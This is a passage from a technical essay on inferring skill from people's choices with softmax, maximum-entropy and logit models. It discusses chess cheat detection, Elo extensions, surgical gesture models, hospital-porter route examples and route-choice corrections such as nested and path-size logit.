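The same model can show when someone plays too well. According to Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, the international chess federation, FIDE, uses Regan's system to look for players who are secretly getting moves from an engine. For each position i, the model gives the probability rᵢ that an honest player with a given rating would choose the engine's first move. The test compares the expected number of matches with the actual number:

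z = (Σmᵢ − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

where mᵢ is 1 if the player chose the engine's first move and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model expects a 55% match rate over 250 positions. That is 137.5 matches, with a standard deviation of 7.9. The system raises a flag at a z of around 4, which in this case takes 169 matches, or 68%. An honest player would reach that level by luck about once in 32,000 tournaments, so a federation that checked 100,000 honest performances should still expect about three false flags.

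Turk and Polson object that summing over positions ignores which ones the player got right. Two players who each match the engine in 20 of the same 40 positions have the same z. But one may match it in the easy positions and miss the hard ones, as honest players usually do, while the other does the reverse, which is much more suspicious.

The objection applies equally to β in plain softmax, because for a given set of positions the estimate depends only on the total value lost. Two players who face the same positions and lose the same total get the same β, even if one erred only in simple positions.

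To show the effect, Turk and Polson simulated honest games with the accuracy usually reported for Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, and then rearranged the move quality so that the best moves came in the hardest positions. The z-score was −1.05 in both cases. Their own test, which tracks how accuracy and difficulty rise and fall over time, caught 61% of the rearranged players within 40 games and flagged 0.3% of the honest ones. It did poorly when the simulated cheat took a little help on every move. That kind of cheating is easy to detect from simple totals, so they recommend using their test together with totals.

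The argument about sums is sound, but the detection rates come entirely from simulated players. In the main simulation, the cheat's accuracy improves one move after a hard position. Consulting an engine in a hard position would improve the move played in that position, so it is unclear how well the test would work on real cheats.

### What moves add to game results

If moves carry so much information, adding them to Elo should make ratings respond faster when a player improves. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) tests this with a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe how people accumulate noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. After each move, the system compares the value lost with the loss expected at the player's rating and adds the difference to a running total. When the total crosses an upper or lower threshold, the system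 adjusts the rating up or down. These adjustments fade over later games, while the usual Elo updates continue.

Zhou and colleagues used about 10 million games from the website Lichess, played in January 2019. They excluded the fastest games and players with fewer than 100 games, and looked for periods when a player's smoothed rating was clearly rising or falling. During those periods the adjustment was in the right direction 53.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Larger adjustments were right more often, so 74% of the total adjustment was in the right direction. The new system reached each rating level an average of 0.28 games before ordinary Elo did.

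This is a very small gain, although Zhou and colleagues describe the system as significantly faster. The adjustment's correlation with the change in Elo over the next few games was about 0.03, which explains roughly 0.1% of the variation. But the test made it hard for move-level evidence to improve on Elo. After 100 games, a player's Elo rating is already a good estimate of their strength, and moves should help most with newcomers, whom the study left out. The system also ignores the alternatives to each move, which Regan and Haworth's model uses to judge how difficult the choice was.

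### Difficulty and skill

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, asked whether errors depend more on the player or on the position. They studied endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved completely, so they did not need engine values. The solutions show whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened this result, for example by turning a win into a draw.

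Their data contained 24.6 million decisions by online amateurs and 880,000 by top tournament players. They compared how well the player's Elo rating, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position predicted blunders. Difficulty was a significantly better predictor than either of the others. Even its two simplest measures, the number of legal moves and the number of those that are blunders, were informative. The blunder rate generally kept rising with the number of bad moves, right up to positions with only one safe move, even though that move is often an obvious recapture.

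Softmax predicts something very similar, so this finding need not be a problem for measuring skill from choices. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, and a player is ten times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. The player blunders 0.5% of the time if one of the 20 moves is a blunder, and 66% of the time if 19 are. For a better player, with a ratio of 20 to 1, the rates are 0.3% and 49%. Going from one blunder to 19 multiplies the blunder rate by more than a hundred, while switching to the better player at most halves it. Raw error rates are therefore a bad way to compare people who faced different positions, which is why the model includes the alternatives available to each player.

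Value gaps do not capture every kind of difficulty. Two positions can have the same gaps even though the best move is obvious in one and takes a ten-move calculation to find in the other. Regan and Haworth suggest also using the values that an engine gives after shallower searches, an idea that belongs with models of limited planning.

Later work complicates the link between difficulty and poor play. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 moves from professional tournaments. It compared the players with an engine restricted to roughly human strength and used a much stronger engine to judge both. In complex positions, the players departed from the restricted engine's choices more often but did not play systematically worse. This doesn't contradict Anderson and colleagues, because complex positions are hard for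 the restricted engine too, but it shows that disagreement with an engine is a poor measure of error. Quick decisions also differed more often from the restricted engine's, yet they tended to be better, which Strittmatter and colleagues attribute to intuition and experience.

### Equally good moves and practical choices

The percentage of moves that match the engine's first choice can understate a player's skill when several moves are equally good. If five moves are tied, a perfect player who chooses among them at random will match the engine only 20% of the time, despite losing no value. The z-score accounts for this because the expected number of matches is lower in such positions. Regan and Haworth found that people chose the first-listed of several tied moves more often than the others. They suspect that this move had looked better in the engine's shallower searches, and they added a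 small correction for the effect.

Value loss handles exact ties properly but can still penalise harmless choices, because an engine may rate one drawing move 0.3 pawns above another. Anderson and colleagues give this as a reason for using solved endgames, where all drawing moves have exactly the same value.

A more serious difficulty is that engine values assume perfect play from both sides, but human opponents make mistakes. Suppose a player can choose a safe move that guarantees a draw, worth half a point, or a tricky one that the engine rates half a pawn lower. The opponent finds the right reply to the tricky move 60% of the time. The player averages 0.4 points when that happens and 0.9 when it doesn't. The tricky move is then worth 0.6 points on average, so it is the better choice against this opponent, but the model records it as an error of half a pawn. LaMar's action values allow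 for the test-taker's own future mistakes, but a fair value for the tricky move would also have to allow for the opponent's.

Regan and colleagues acknowledge that their model measures how players deal with the challenges they face, not the challenges they set for their opponents, so it may favour quiet positional players over tactical ones. Positions that engines rate as equal may also not be equal for people. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports a reproducible skew in the results of games played from such positions.

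Engine values may underrate Bobby Fischer. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) used an engine to measure how many expected points each player's moves lost per game. Fischer lost 0.75, more than Garry Kasparov's 0.71 and Carlsen's 0.66. On a second score, which also counts the actual results, the three were level. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more mistakes from his opponents. But Ismail did not adjust the grandmasters' second scores for the strength of their opponents, so Fischer may simply have faced weaker ones.

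## Does the model assume a single best strategy?

A chess player who sets traps can get too low a skill estimate, because engine values don't account for the opponent's weaknesses. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) object more broadly that most existing ways of estimating expertise assume "a unique mode of expert behavior" and so can label people who use a different strategy as novices. All three worked on the 2019 kitting study, and they include its softmax model in the criticism.

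Their argument has four premises:

1. Skilled people can reach the same goal by different strategies.
2. The estimation method has one standard of expert behaviour.
3. A skilled person with a different strategy will depart from that standard.
4. The method interprets departures from the standard as a lack of skill.

If all four premises are true, the method will misclassify some experts as novices. Premise 1 is true of most tasks, and premise 4 describes how these methods work. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to assess because "one standard" could mean a single optimal sequence of actions, a recorded pattern of expert behaviour, or a ranking of the available actions that the observer and the person are supposed to share. Softmax over Q* requires only the shared ranking.

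### Several best sequences

The softmax model uses only the travel time to the ward through each exit from the porter's current position. It doesn't compare the trip with a planned route. Suppose two corridors both reach the ward in four minutes and a third takes five. At β = 0.5, the porter has a 38% chance of taking each fast corridor and a 23% chance of taking the slow one. At β = 5, the figures are 49.8% and 0.3%. The two fast corridors have equal probabilities at every β, so the porter's choice between them doesn't help us estimate β.

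Whole routes can also be equally good. If the ward is three blocks east and three blocks north in a grid of corridors, there are 20 shortest routes, and every step on all of them has a value gap of 0. The porter can even start on one and finish on another. *Two Markov solution process models for the assessment of planning* similarly considers the full set of states, moves and solution paths in the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people rearrange balls on pegs, instead of only whether the person got the answer right.

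A softmax model can allow for more than one optimal sequence. In the kitting study, the planner searched for every optimal sequence, and any action that began one of them counted as optimal. A participant who unloaded the parts in an unusual but equally short order was therefore not penalised.

Choosing one of several best actions is still evidence of skill, but weaker evidence than choosing the only best action. At β = 2.20, adding another equally good exit to one of the porter's two-way junctions reduces the upward pull of a correct turn from 0.1 to about 0.05. If every exit is equally good, the pull is 0. In 2019, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues grouped the actions into categories, so finding the one optimal action among hundreds counted for no more than picking one of many optimal actions.

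Softmax predicts that people choose equally often between tied options, which is doubtful. A porter who always goes left when two corridors are equally quick has a habit that the model can't represent. But the habit doesn't affect the estimate of β, because for any β, twenty left turns at such junctions are as probable as any other sequence of twenty best turns there.

Chess players show this kind of bias by favouring the first-listed of several tied moves. The order isn't arbitrary, because a move overtakes another during the engine's search only if its value becomes strictly higher, so a move that draws level stays lower in the list, according to *When is a law natural* (2012). Ties are fairly rare in chess, where just over 90% of positions have a unique best move, according to *London Calling* (2018). Ties are much more common in kitting or in a building with many corridors.

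The 2020 paper's claim that softmax over Q* considers only the best way to do a task is right in one sense, because Q* doesn't depend on how many good continuations an action has. A corridor that opens onto ten four-minute routes has the same value as one that opens onto a single four-minute route. The maximum-entropy model that Carreno-Medrano and colleagues propose uses soft action values, which are higher when there are more good routes. But softmax over Q* still doesn't penalise anyone for taking one of several good routes.

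### Comparing people with recorded experts

The objection is much stronger against methods that compare a person with recordings of experts. Megali, Sinigaglia and colleagues describe one such method in *Understanding expertise in surgical gesture by means of Hidden Markov Models*. A hidden Markov model represents a process that moves between unseen states, each of which makes some observations more likely than others.

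Two experienced surgeons and four novices used a keyhole surgery simulator to touch ten virtual spheres, alternating between the left and right instruments. Megali and colleagues recorded the positions of the instrument tips 60 times a second and classified each half-second of movement as one of 20 types. They then fitted a model with three hidden states to the experts' recordings. A new surgeon's score depends on log P(O|λ), where O is their sequence of movement types and λ is the expert model, so a surgeon appears less expert when their sequence is less probable under that model.

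The scores separated the experts from the novices. This is weak evidence, because there were only two experts and the model was built from their recordings. Megali and colleagues also chose the model's settings so that a model of either expert would recognise both, which pushed the method towards a single expert pattern.

In that pattern, after touching a sphere with the right instrument, the experts began to move the left one while the right was still returning to rest. After touching a sphere with the left, they brought it back before they started the right. Megali and colleagues suggest this was because both surgeons were right-handed and could manage the right instrument without paying attention to it. A left-handed expert might well do the opposite, and the model would then give equally good work a lower score. The study included no left-handed experts, so it could not test this.

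The problem comes from the choice of experts, not from hidden Markov models themselves. Training on surgeons of both kinds, with enough states to represent both patterns, should reduce it, though a new and better technique would still look improbable. Other methods that learn from examples have the same weakness. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues mention a classifier based on seven performance measures. It was trained with data from people's first day of practice as examples of novices and from their last day as examples of experts. Someone who performs well in an unfamiliar way may not resemble either group.

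The softmax model doesn't need recordings of experts. If a porter finds a quick route that nobody has used before, a planner with a complete map will give every step of it a gap of 0. But someone has to specify the cost of each action, and nobody knows how to do that for hand movements. Megali and colleagues therefore have good reason to count it as a strength of their method that it needs no prior definition of surgical expertise.

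### The menu and the shortcut

Softmax does assume that the observer and the person agree on the value of each action. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues listed this as a limitation of the kitting study, though it was fairly safe there because they had asked everyone to use as few actions as possible. It is less safe outside experiments, where people rarely get such clear instructions.

Strictly speaking, the porter and the observer must agree on how much better one route is than another, as well as on how the routes rank. If a wrong turn adds two minutes to the porter's trip and the observer believes it adds one, the estimated β will be twice the true figure. A disagreement about the ranking does more damage, because the observer then mistakes the porter's consistent choices for consistent errors.

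Suppose someone using a drawing program needs to align two objects on ten occasions. A keyboard shortcut does it in one step. The menu takes two, one to open it and one to click on the command. The user is familiar with the menu and takes it every time. An observer who counts steps gives the menu a value gap of 1, so the probability of choosing it once is 1/(1 + exp(β)), and the likelihood of the whole record is

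L(β) = 1/(1 + exp(β))¹⁰

The middle column of the table shows this likelihood. The right-hand column shows what happens if remembering the shortcut takes as much effort as 1.5 steps. In that case, the shortcut takes the equivalent of 2.5 steps and the menu takes 2.

| β | Counting steps only | Counting the effort of remembering too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 317 |
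| 1 | 1 in 505,000 | 1 in 115 |
| 2.2 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 18 |

If only steps count, the best non-negative estimate is β = 0, the value for random choice, even though the user is perfectly consistent. Negative values, which would mean that the user prefers to waste steps, would fit even better. With the candidate values and prior from the kitting study, the estimate would be 0.5, the lowest value allowed. If the effort of remembering counts too, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The same ten choices can therefore give the lowest or the highest possible estimate, depending on whether the effort of remembering counts, which the observer can't see.

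The estimate β = 0 is clearly wrong as a prediction. A random chooser would take the shortcut about five times in the next ten, but this user will probably never take it. The estimate also doesn't capture differences between people, because someone who took the shortcut four times out of ten would get β = 0 too.

As a judgement of efficiency, though, the verdict is fair and perhaps even generous, because this user wasted ten steps and a random chooser would waste five on average. *Polytomous effectiveness indicators in complex problem solving tasks* likewise treats unnecessary steps as a sign of inefficiency in applying knowledge. An observer who cares only about the number of steps can reasonably give the user a low mark, but would be wrong to conclude that the user chooses erratically or couldn't do better.

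The estimate also depends on which decisions the observer includes. So far the calculation has covered only the choice between the menu and the shortcut. Suppose the open menu has twelve items, and clicking any of the eleven wrong ones opens a window that the user must close before using the shortcut, so that a wrong click has a gap of 2. If the user clicks the right item all ten times and the observer counts these choices too, the estimate rises from 0 to 1.4. The user is good at finding commands in menus, but the choices between the menu and the shortcut don't show this on their own.

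Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also defined expertise differently in their two papers. In 2019, an expert was someone who followed the observer's optimal policy, whereas in 2020, expertise was the ability to choose the actions that best fit one's own objective. A user who finds shortcuts tiresome to remember could therefore be a novice by the 2019 definition and an expert by the 2020 one. The right definition depends on the purpose. A hospital that needs its trolleys delivered quickly has good reason to judge porters by its own objective, but a robot deciding whether to teach someone the shortcut would need to know why they avoid it.

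One possible reason is that the user has never heard of the shortcut. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for mistaken beliefs about value by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × R̂), where R̂ is the person's current estimate of the reward. Someone who acts reliably on a false belief can then have a high β. The model also assumes that people learn, so that the total error in their estimates over T choices grows no faster than T^α, with α below 1, and the average error per choice shrinks towards zero. At α = 0.5, making 100 times as many choices cuts the bound on the average error to a tenth. A user who never discovers the shortcut would violate this assumption, because their error stays the same.

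### Longer routes and different solutions

Suppose a porter who never gets lost prefers a five-minute route past the garden for its own sake, although the direct route takes four. If the model scores routes by time alone, the turn towards the garden has a gap of 1 and the steps that follow have gaps of 0, so the detour counts against the porter only once. If the trip also includes nine two-way junctions where a wrong turn adds a minute, and the porter gets them all right, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 2.20. Without the detour it would be infinite. The supervisor could correctly conclude that the porter wastes a minute on every trip, but not that the porter is weak at navigation.

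In a 2020 paper, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues simulated the effect of wrong assumptions about preferences. Simulated people steered a robot across maps with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. They differed in expertise and in how much they cared about each rule. One version of the estimator inferred these preferences together with expertise, while another assumed a single, deliberately wrong set of preferences.

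After 20 trips, the estimator with the wrong preferences made larger errors about expertise than the one that also inferred preferences, especially for people with medium or high expertise. Both estimators distinguished low expertise from higher levels, but their estimates didn't show how low it was. Using 40 trips improved only the estimator that inferred preferences.

This supports the part of the objection about a shared ranking of actions. It doesn't show that softmax over Q* penalises different strategies in general, because both versions used the same maximum-entropy model and differed only in what they assumed about preferences. The simulated people also followed that model exactly. Because the researchers deliberately chose incorrect preferences, the size of the errors is a poor guide to how wrong a sensible observer of real people would be.

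Programming exercises raise a different problem, because the observer may define the goal too narrowly. Suppose a teacher asks for a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 100. The teacher's program uses a loop, but one pupil uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. If the planner measures the distance to the teacher's program, the pupil's edits look like a series of mistakes. If it measures the distance to the nearest program that gives the right answer, an efficient route to the formula has no gaps. Softmax can handle either goal. But finding every correct program is much harder than finding every route through a hospital, so a real planner might well miss some correct programs.

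Salomons and Scassellati (2024), in *Time-dependant Bayesian knowledge tracing*, point out that most systems for tracking people's skills deal with tasks that have a single right answer, such as arithmetic. Programs and electronic circuits can have several correct solutions, and people often take apart and rebuild their own work. An observer who counts edits would treat the rebuilding as waste, even when it leads to a better program.

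Their method estimates the probability that a person has mastered each skill, such as writing a loop, and updates it while the person works. It allows for the time people usually need before they attempt a skill, so a pupil who hasn't written a loop in the first minute doesn't appear unable to write one. This avoids comparing the whole program with a model answer, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the pupil who uses the formula never writes a loop, and the method could eventually treat that as a missing skill.

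LaMar found a similar difficulty in a science task in which pupils drew a food web connecting grass, crickets, lizards, kangaroos and kookaburras. About 54% drew the arrows in the forward direction, and 9% drew the same web with the arrows reversed. With a single answer key, the second group would seem to know almost nothing about who eats whom. LaMar therefore gave the model two answer keys and estimated which one each pupil was following and how well. The reversed arrows could still count as a misunderstanding, but a pupil who made one consistent error would no longer look like someone drawing arrows at random.

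### When a different strategy lowers the estimate

The pull of each choice on β gives an exact condition. Suppose the record so far gives an estimate of β₀, and the person then uses a different strategy for the next several decisions. With no prior, or with a normal one, the new estimate is lower than β₀ if and only if

Σ gap(s,a) > Σ E[gap | s, β₀]

unless β₀ was already at the lowest value allowed. Both sums run over the new decisions. The left side adds up the value gaps of the actions the person took, and the right side adds up the average gaps that the model expects from someone with β₀ in the same states. The condition is exact because the slope of the log-likelihood never increases as β rises, so if the total pull at β₀ is downwards, the new peak must be below β₀.

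For a porter with an estimate of 2.20, the expected gap at each two-way junction is 0.1 minutes, so a strategy that adds a minute at one junction in ten leaves the estimate unchanged. Adding a minute at one junction in five lowers the estimate, and doing so at one in twenty raises it. In a task without chance, the gaps over a complete trip add up to the extra time the trip takes, so the estimate falls if the strategy wastes more time than the model predicts for that person.

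Choosing a strategy that isn't the best can raise a low estimate of β if the alternatives are bad enough. Suppose a junction has exits with gaps of 0, 1 and 10 minutes. If the current estimate is β = 0.1, the expected gap is about 2 minutes, so choosing the exit with a gap of 1 minute raises the estimate.

The condition contains only actions and values, so two strategies that lead to the same actions always produce the same estimate. In short tasks, different strategies may often lead to the same actions. *Latent program modeling* tested how accurately simulated strategies could be identified from their actions in a route-finding problem from PISA 2012, an international survey of school pupils. Accuracy was 0.72 on the original problem and rose with problem size, to 0.90 in some versions.

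A strategy whose steps all have gaps of 0 can't lower the estimate, however unusual it is. But it may raise the estimate less than another perfect strategy, because a route with fewer wrong exits gives the porter fewer chances to show skill.

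## Many routes, similar actions and maximum-entropy models

The maximum-entropy model that Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used in 2020 assigns a probability to each complete route, so an exit is more probable when it leads to many reasonable routes. This is the basis of their claim that the model accounts for every way of doing a task.

### From whole routes to single actions

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about from the routes they drive. Many distributions over routes would match the drivers' average mileage on each type of road and their average number of turns. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most spread-out of these, for the same reason as the supervisor who knows only the average cost-to-go. For a task without chance, the result is a softmax over routes:

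P(route) = exp(−β × cost of route) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all routes to the destination. Routes with equal costs are equally probable.

The probability of an action is the total probability of the routes that begin with it. Write Z(s) for the sum over all routes from state s, and Z(s,a) for the part that comes from routes beginning with action a. If the action has reward r and leads to state s′, every one of those routes includes the factor exp(βr), so

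Z(s,a) = exp(βr) × Z(s′)

and Z(s) is the sum of Z(s,a) over the available actions. Taking logarithms and dividing by β turns these sums back into minutes, and gives the soft values:

Q_soft(s,a) = r + V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s,a))

The probability of action a in state s is Z(s,a)/Z(s), which equals exp(β(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))). This is the usual softmax formula with soft values in place of Q*. A planner can compute the soft values backwards from the destination, where V_soft is 0.

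The second formula, a log-sum-exp, acts as a softened maximum. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) point out in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that replacing it with an ordinary maximum gives the standard algorithm for finding the best policy.

Their 2010 paper also handles chance properly, which the 2008 model only approximated. Suppose the stairs always take 4 minutes, while the lift takes 2 minutes half the time and 10 minutes the other half. The 2008 approximation averages exp(−β × cost) over the outcomes, which gives the lucky outcome far too much weight. At β = 1 it predicts the porter will take the lift 79% of the time, although the lift is 2 minutes slower on average. The 2010 version averages the soft values instead and predicts 12%.

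The same policy can also be described as that of a person who maximises their return plus an entropy bonus, which is the assumption given in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The weight on the bonus is the temperature, 1/β. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues (2020) instead use β for the temperature itself.

### One short route and six longer ones

Suppose the porter's left exit leads to a single four-minute route. The right exit leads to a hall with six corridors, and the trip takes five minutes in total through any of them. Q* for the right exit is −5, but its soft value is −5 + (ln 6)/β, which is −3.2 at β = 1 and −4.4 at β = 3. At β = 1 the right exit has a higher soft value than the left one, even though every route through it is slower.

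The table shows the probability of going right:

| β | Softmax over Q* | Softmax over soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 27% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4% |

The first row shows that β = 0 means the porter picks an exit at random under Q* but a route at random under the maximum-entropy model, and six of the seven routes go right.

The perceptual-error account of softmax explains the difference. If the porter misjudges each of the seven routes independently and takes the one that looks fastest, the six longer routes give six chances for one to look faster than the short route. But if the porter judges each exit as a whole, the right-hand exit has only one chance to look faster.

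Suppose the supervisor sees the porter go right and wants to know whether β is 1 or 3. Under Q*, the turn is 5.7 times as likely at β = 1 as at β = 3. Under soft values it is 3.0 times as likely, so taking a longer route is weaker evidence of low skill.

This effect depends on the number of variants and can reverse. If the left exit leads to six four-minute routes and the right exit to one five-minute route, going right is 7.0 times as likely at β = 1 as at β = 3. The porter wastes one minute in both examples. Under the maximum-entropy model, a mistake is therefore weaker evidence of low skill than under softmax over Q* when the chosen strategy has many variants, and stronger evidence when it has few.

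The maximum-entropy model also gives a low probability to a strategy with few variants when it is just as good as the others. If all seven routes take four minutes, the lone route has a probability of 14% at every β. A porter who takes it ten times in a row has made no mistake, but the probability of this is about 1 in 282 million under the model, compared with 1 in 1,024 under softmax over Q*. Neither figure depends on β, so the estimate of skill stays the same, but the model can distort other inferences. Suppose the lone route's exit is also the only sensible way to a second ward, and the supervisor considers the two destinations equally likely. If the porter takes that exit once, the odds in favour of the second ward are 7 to 1 under the maximum-entropy model, but 2 to 1 under softmax over Q*.

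Data from real drivers give the maximum-entropy model some support. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested their model on 7,403 trips that they had not used to fit it. Its most probable route matched at least 90% of the distance actually driven on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.4% for softmax over Q*. It also gave the actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability on average as softmax did. However, Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model over a limited class of reasonably good routes, so it did not spread probability over terrible ones, which may explain part of the second result. The study did not test whether β measures a driver's skill.

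### What this does to estimates of skill

For a complete trip without chance, the maximum-entropy model has a convenient property. Multiplying the probabilities of the porter's actions makes all the intermediate soft values cancel, as the intermediate costs did in the kitting study. This leaves

log L(β) = −β × total cost − log Z(s₁)

where s₁ is the starting state. Nothing about the route appears in the formula except its total cost. Two porters who start from the same place and take equally long therefore get exactly the same estimate, however different their routes. Under Q*, their estimates could differ.

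To this extent, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues are right that their model accommodates different ways of doing a task. But it does so by reducing β to a rescaled score, so on complete records of one task, β would rank people exactly by total cost, apart from ties. The model is more useful for unfinished records, where the number of routes still open matters.

It also works poorly for very weak performers. The sum Z includes routes with loops and detours, and the number of these grows with length. If the porter has ten possible moves each minute and few of them end the trip, the number of routes grows almost tenfold with each extra minute, while the weight of each route falls by a factor of exp(β). The sum is then finite only if β is above about ln 10, or 2.3. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that the sum can be infinite even when every step has a negative reward. A time limit or a discount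 on later rewards avoids this, and Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use both. For weak performers, however, the predictions then depend on the limit or discount chosen. The planner must also recompute the soft values for every candidate β, as LaMar's did.

### Red buses and blue buses

The number of routes matters because of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under softmax over routes, the odds between any two routes stay the same when others are added, so each route added to one side takes probability from the other side, even if it is nearly a copy of an existing one.

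The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony, to which he added the same symphony under a different conductor. In the better-known version, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. As Blavatskyy (2023) describes the example, the car's probability should stay at 50% and the blue bus's should halve to 25%, leaving 25% for the red bus. Luce's rule gives each option a third, because it keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1 to 1.

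Pitis gives a recent example in which a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers, ten of them paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the distinct answer 9%.

The perceptual-error account assumes that errors are independent across options. This assumption fails for the buses because someone who misjudges the blue bus will misjudge the red one in the same way.

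Softmax over Q* has the same weakness within a single state. If the six longer corridors opened directly onto the porter's junction instead of onto a hall behind one exit, the porter would have seven exits to choose from. The chance of taking a longer route at β = 1 would then rise from 27% to 69%, the same as in the maximum-entropy model. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Softmax over Q* gives the separate road a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. These probabilities change on the way back because the roads divide at different places, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each road a third in both directions.

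For three equally good routes that separate only near the end, 50%, 25% and 25% may well be the better prediction. But softmax over Q* gives these probabilities only because of where the junctions are, and would give the same ones if the two roads separated after ten metres and never met again before B.

### Counting options changes β

The number of options also affects the estimate of β directly. Suppose a porter takes a best exit 90% of the time, and every wrong exit adds one minute. The table shows the β that fits this record for different numbers of exits:

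| Best exits | Wrong exits | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.11 |

In the last row, choosing at random would find a best exit 91% of the time, so a success rate of 90% is slightly worse than chance. That comparison is reasonable if the ten exits are real alternatives, but much less so if they are ten doors into the same corridor, or if an observer has divided one action into ten because the software records each mouse position separately.

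Kitting makes this problem acute because the simulation has hundreds of possible actions. In a state with one optimal action and 199 mistakes, each with a gap of 2, someone with β = 0.5 would find the optimal action only 1.3% of the time if all 200 counted separately. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by making the probabilities of the categories add up to one:

P(category) = exp(−β × gap of category) / Σ exp(−β × gap)

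The sum includes only the categories (optimal, redundant and mistaken) that are available. In the same state, the chance of an optimal action at β = 0.5 is now 73%. When all three categories are available, the chance is 51% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 5. These two figures are at the top of the ranges of 33% to 50% and 93% to 99% that Carreno-Medrano and colleagues report. Their printed formula adds up the costs instead of the exponentials. This must be a slip, because the probabilities would then not add up to one.

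The categories make β independent of how finely the software divides the actions, but they also discard real differences in difficulty. The number of bad options matters to people, as the chess endgames showed. The method also relies on every action in kitting carrying the same penalty. In a hospital, where wrong turns might add 50, 60 or 75 seconds, the observer would have to decide where one category ends and the next begins.

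### Nested logit

Economists deal with similar options by grouping them. In a nested logit model, which Pitis recommends for near-duplicates, the observer divides the actions into groups called nests. Within nest k, choices follow softmax with a parameter βₖ:

P(a | nest k) ∝ exp(βₖ Q(a))

The value of the nest as a whole is a log-sum-exp over its members, and a second parameter, μ, governs the choice between nests:

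P(nest k) ∝ exp(μ × (1/βₖ) log Σ exp(βₖ Q(a)))

If μ equals every βₖ, this is ordinary softmax. If μ is smaller, similar actions compete mainly with one another.

Suppose the six five-minute routes form one nest and the four-minute route forms another. The six routes then have the same weight as 6^(μ/βₖ) separate routes, a number that approaches one as βₖ grows. With μ = 1 and βₖ = 3, they count as 1.8 routes, and the porter takes one of them 40% of the time. This is between the 27% predicted by softmax over Q* and the 69% predicted by the maximum-entropy model.

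μ and βₖ both describe how reliably the porter chooses, so the model no longer gives a single estimate of skill. One solution is to fix their ratio and estimate only μ. With the ratio at 1/3, going right is 4.8 times as likely at μ = 1 as at μ = 3. However, a record of one person's choices may be too short to estimate the ratio along with their skill, so the ratio may have to come from another source.

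### Overlapping routes

Nests work badly when routes overlap in complicated ways, since a route may share its first half with one neighbour and its second half with another. Transport researchers therefore adjust the value of each route according to how much of it other routes share. Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006) describe an early version, C-logit, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the overlap. Its inventors gave three ways to measure the overlap but no guidance on choosing between them. This led Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire to propose path-size logit in 1999, which in its basic form is

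P(route i) ∝ PSᵢ × exp(−β × Cᵢ)

PSᵢ = Σ (cₐ/Cᵢ) × (1/Nₐ)

The sum runs over the links a in route i. Cᵢ is the cost of the whole route, cₐ is the cost of link a, and Nₐ is the number of routes under consideration that use that link. A route that shares no links with the others has a path size of 1, and each of two identical routes has a path size of 1/2.

Suppose the porter's six longer routes share their first four minutes and separate only for the last minute. Each has a path size of (4/5 × 1/6) + (1/5 × 1) = 1/3, so together they count as two routes. At β = 1, the porter then has a 42% chance of taking one of the six. If the routes shared nothing, they would count as six, as they do in the maximum-entropy model.

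The result also depends on which routes the observer considers. If a thirty-minute tour of the building shares its first three minutes with the four-minute route, including the tour cuts the short route's path size from 1 to 0.625, even though no porter would take it. Duncan, Watling and Connors (2020), in *Path Size Logit route choice models*, describe problems with the existing versions and propose an adaptive one that they say is internally consistent. The theoretical basis also came late. *The path size factor revisited* finds no satisfactory derivation of the earlier correction terms and derives a new one by simplifying nested logit.

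### Weighting by similarity

A robot arm can move from one place to another along a continuous range of paths, which have no links to count. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, therefore use degrees of similarity. They describe each path by features, such as its length or its distance from an obstacle, and divide its weight by its total similarity to all the available paths. For a finite set of paths, with β written explicitly, their rule is

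P(path i) ∝ exp(β Rᵢ) / Σ s(i,j)

where Rᵢ is the reward of path i and the sum runs over all paths j, including i itself. The similarity s(i,j) is exp(−d²/2σ²), apart from a constant, where d is the distance between the two paths' features. Six identical paths each have their weight divided by six, so they count as one. Six very different paths keep their full weight.

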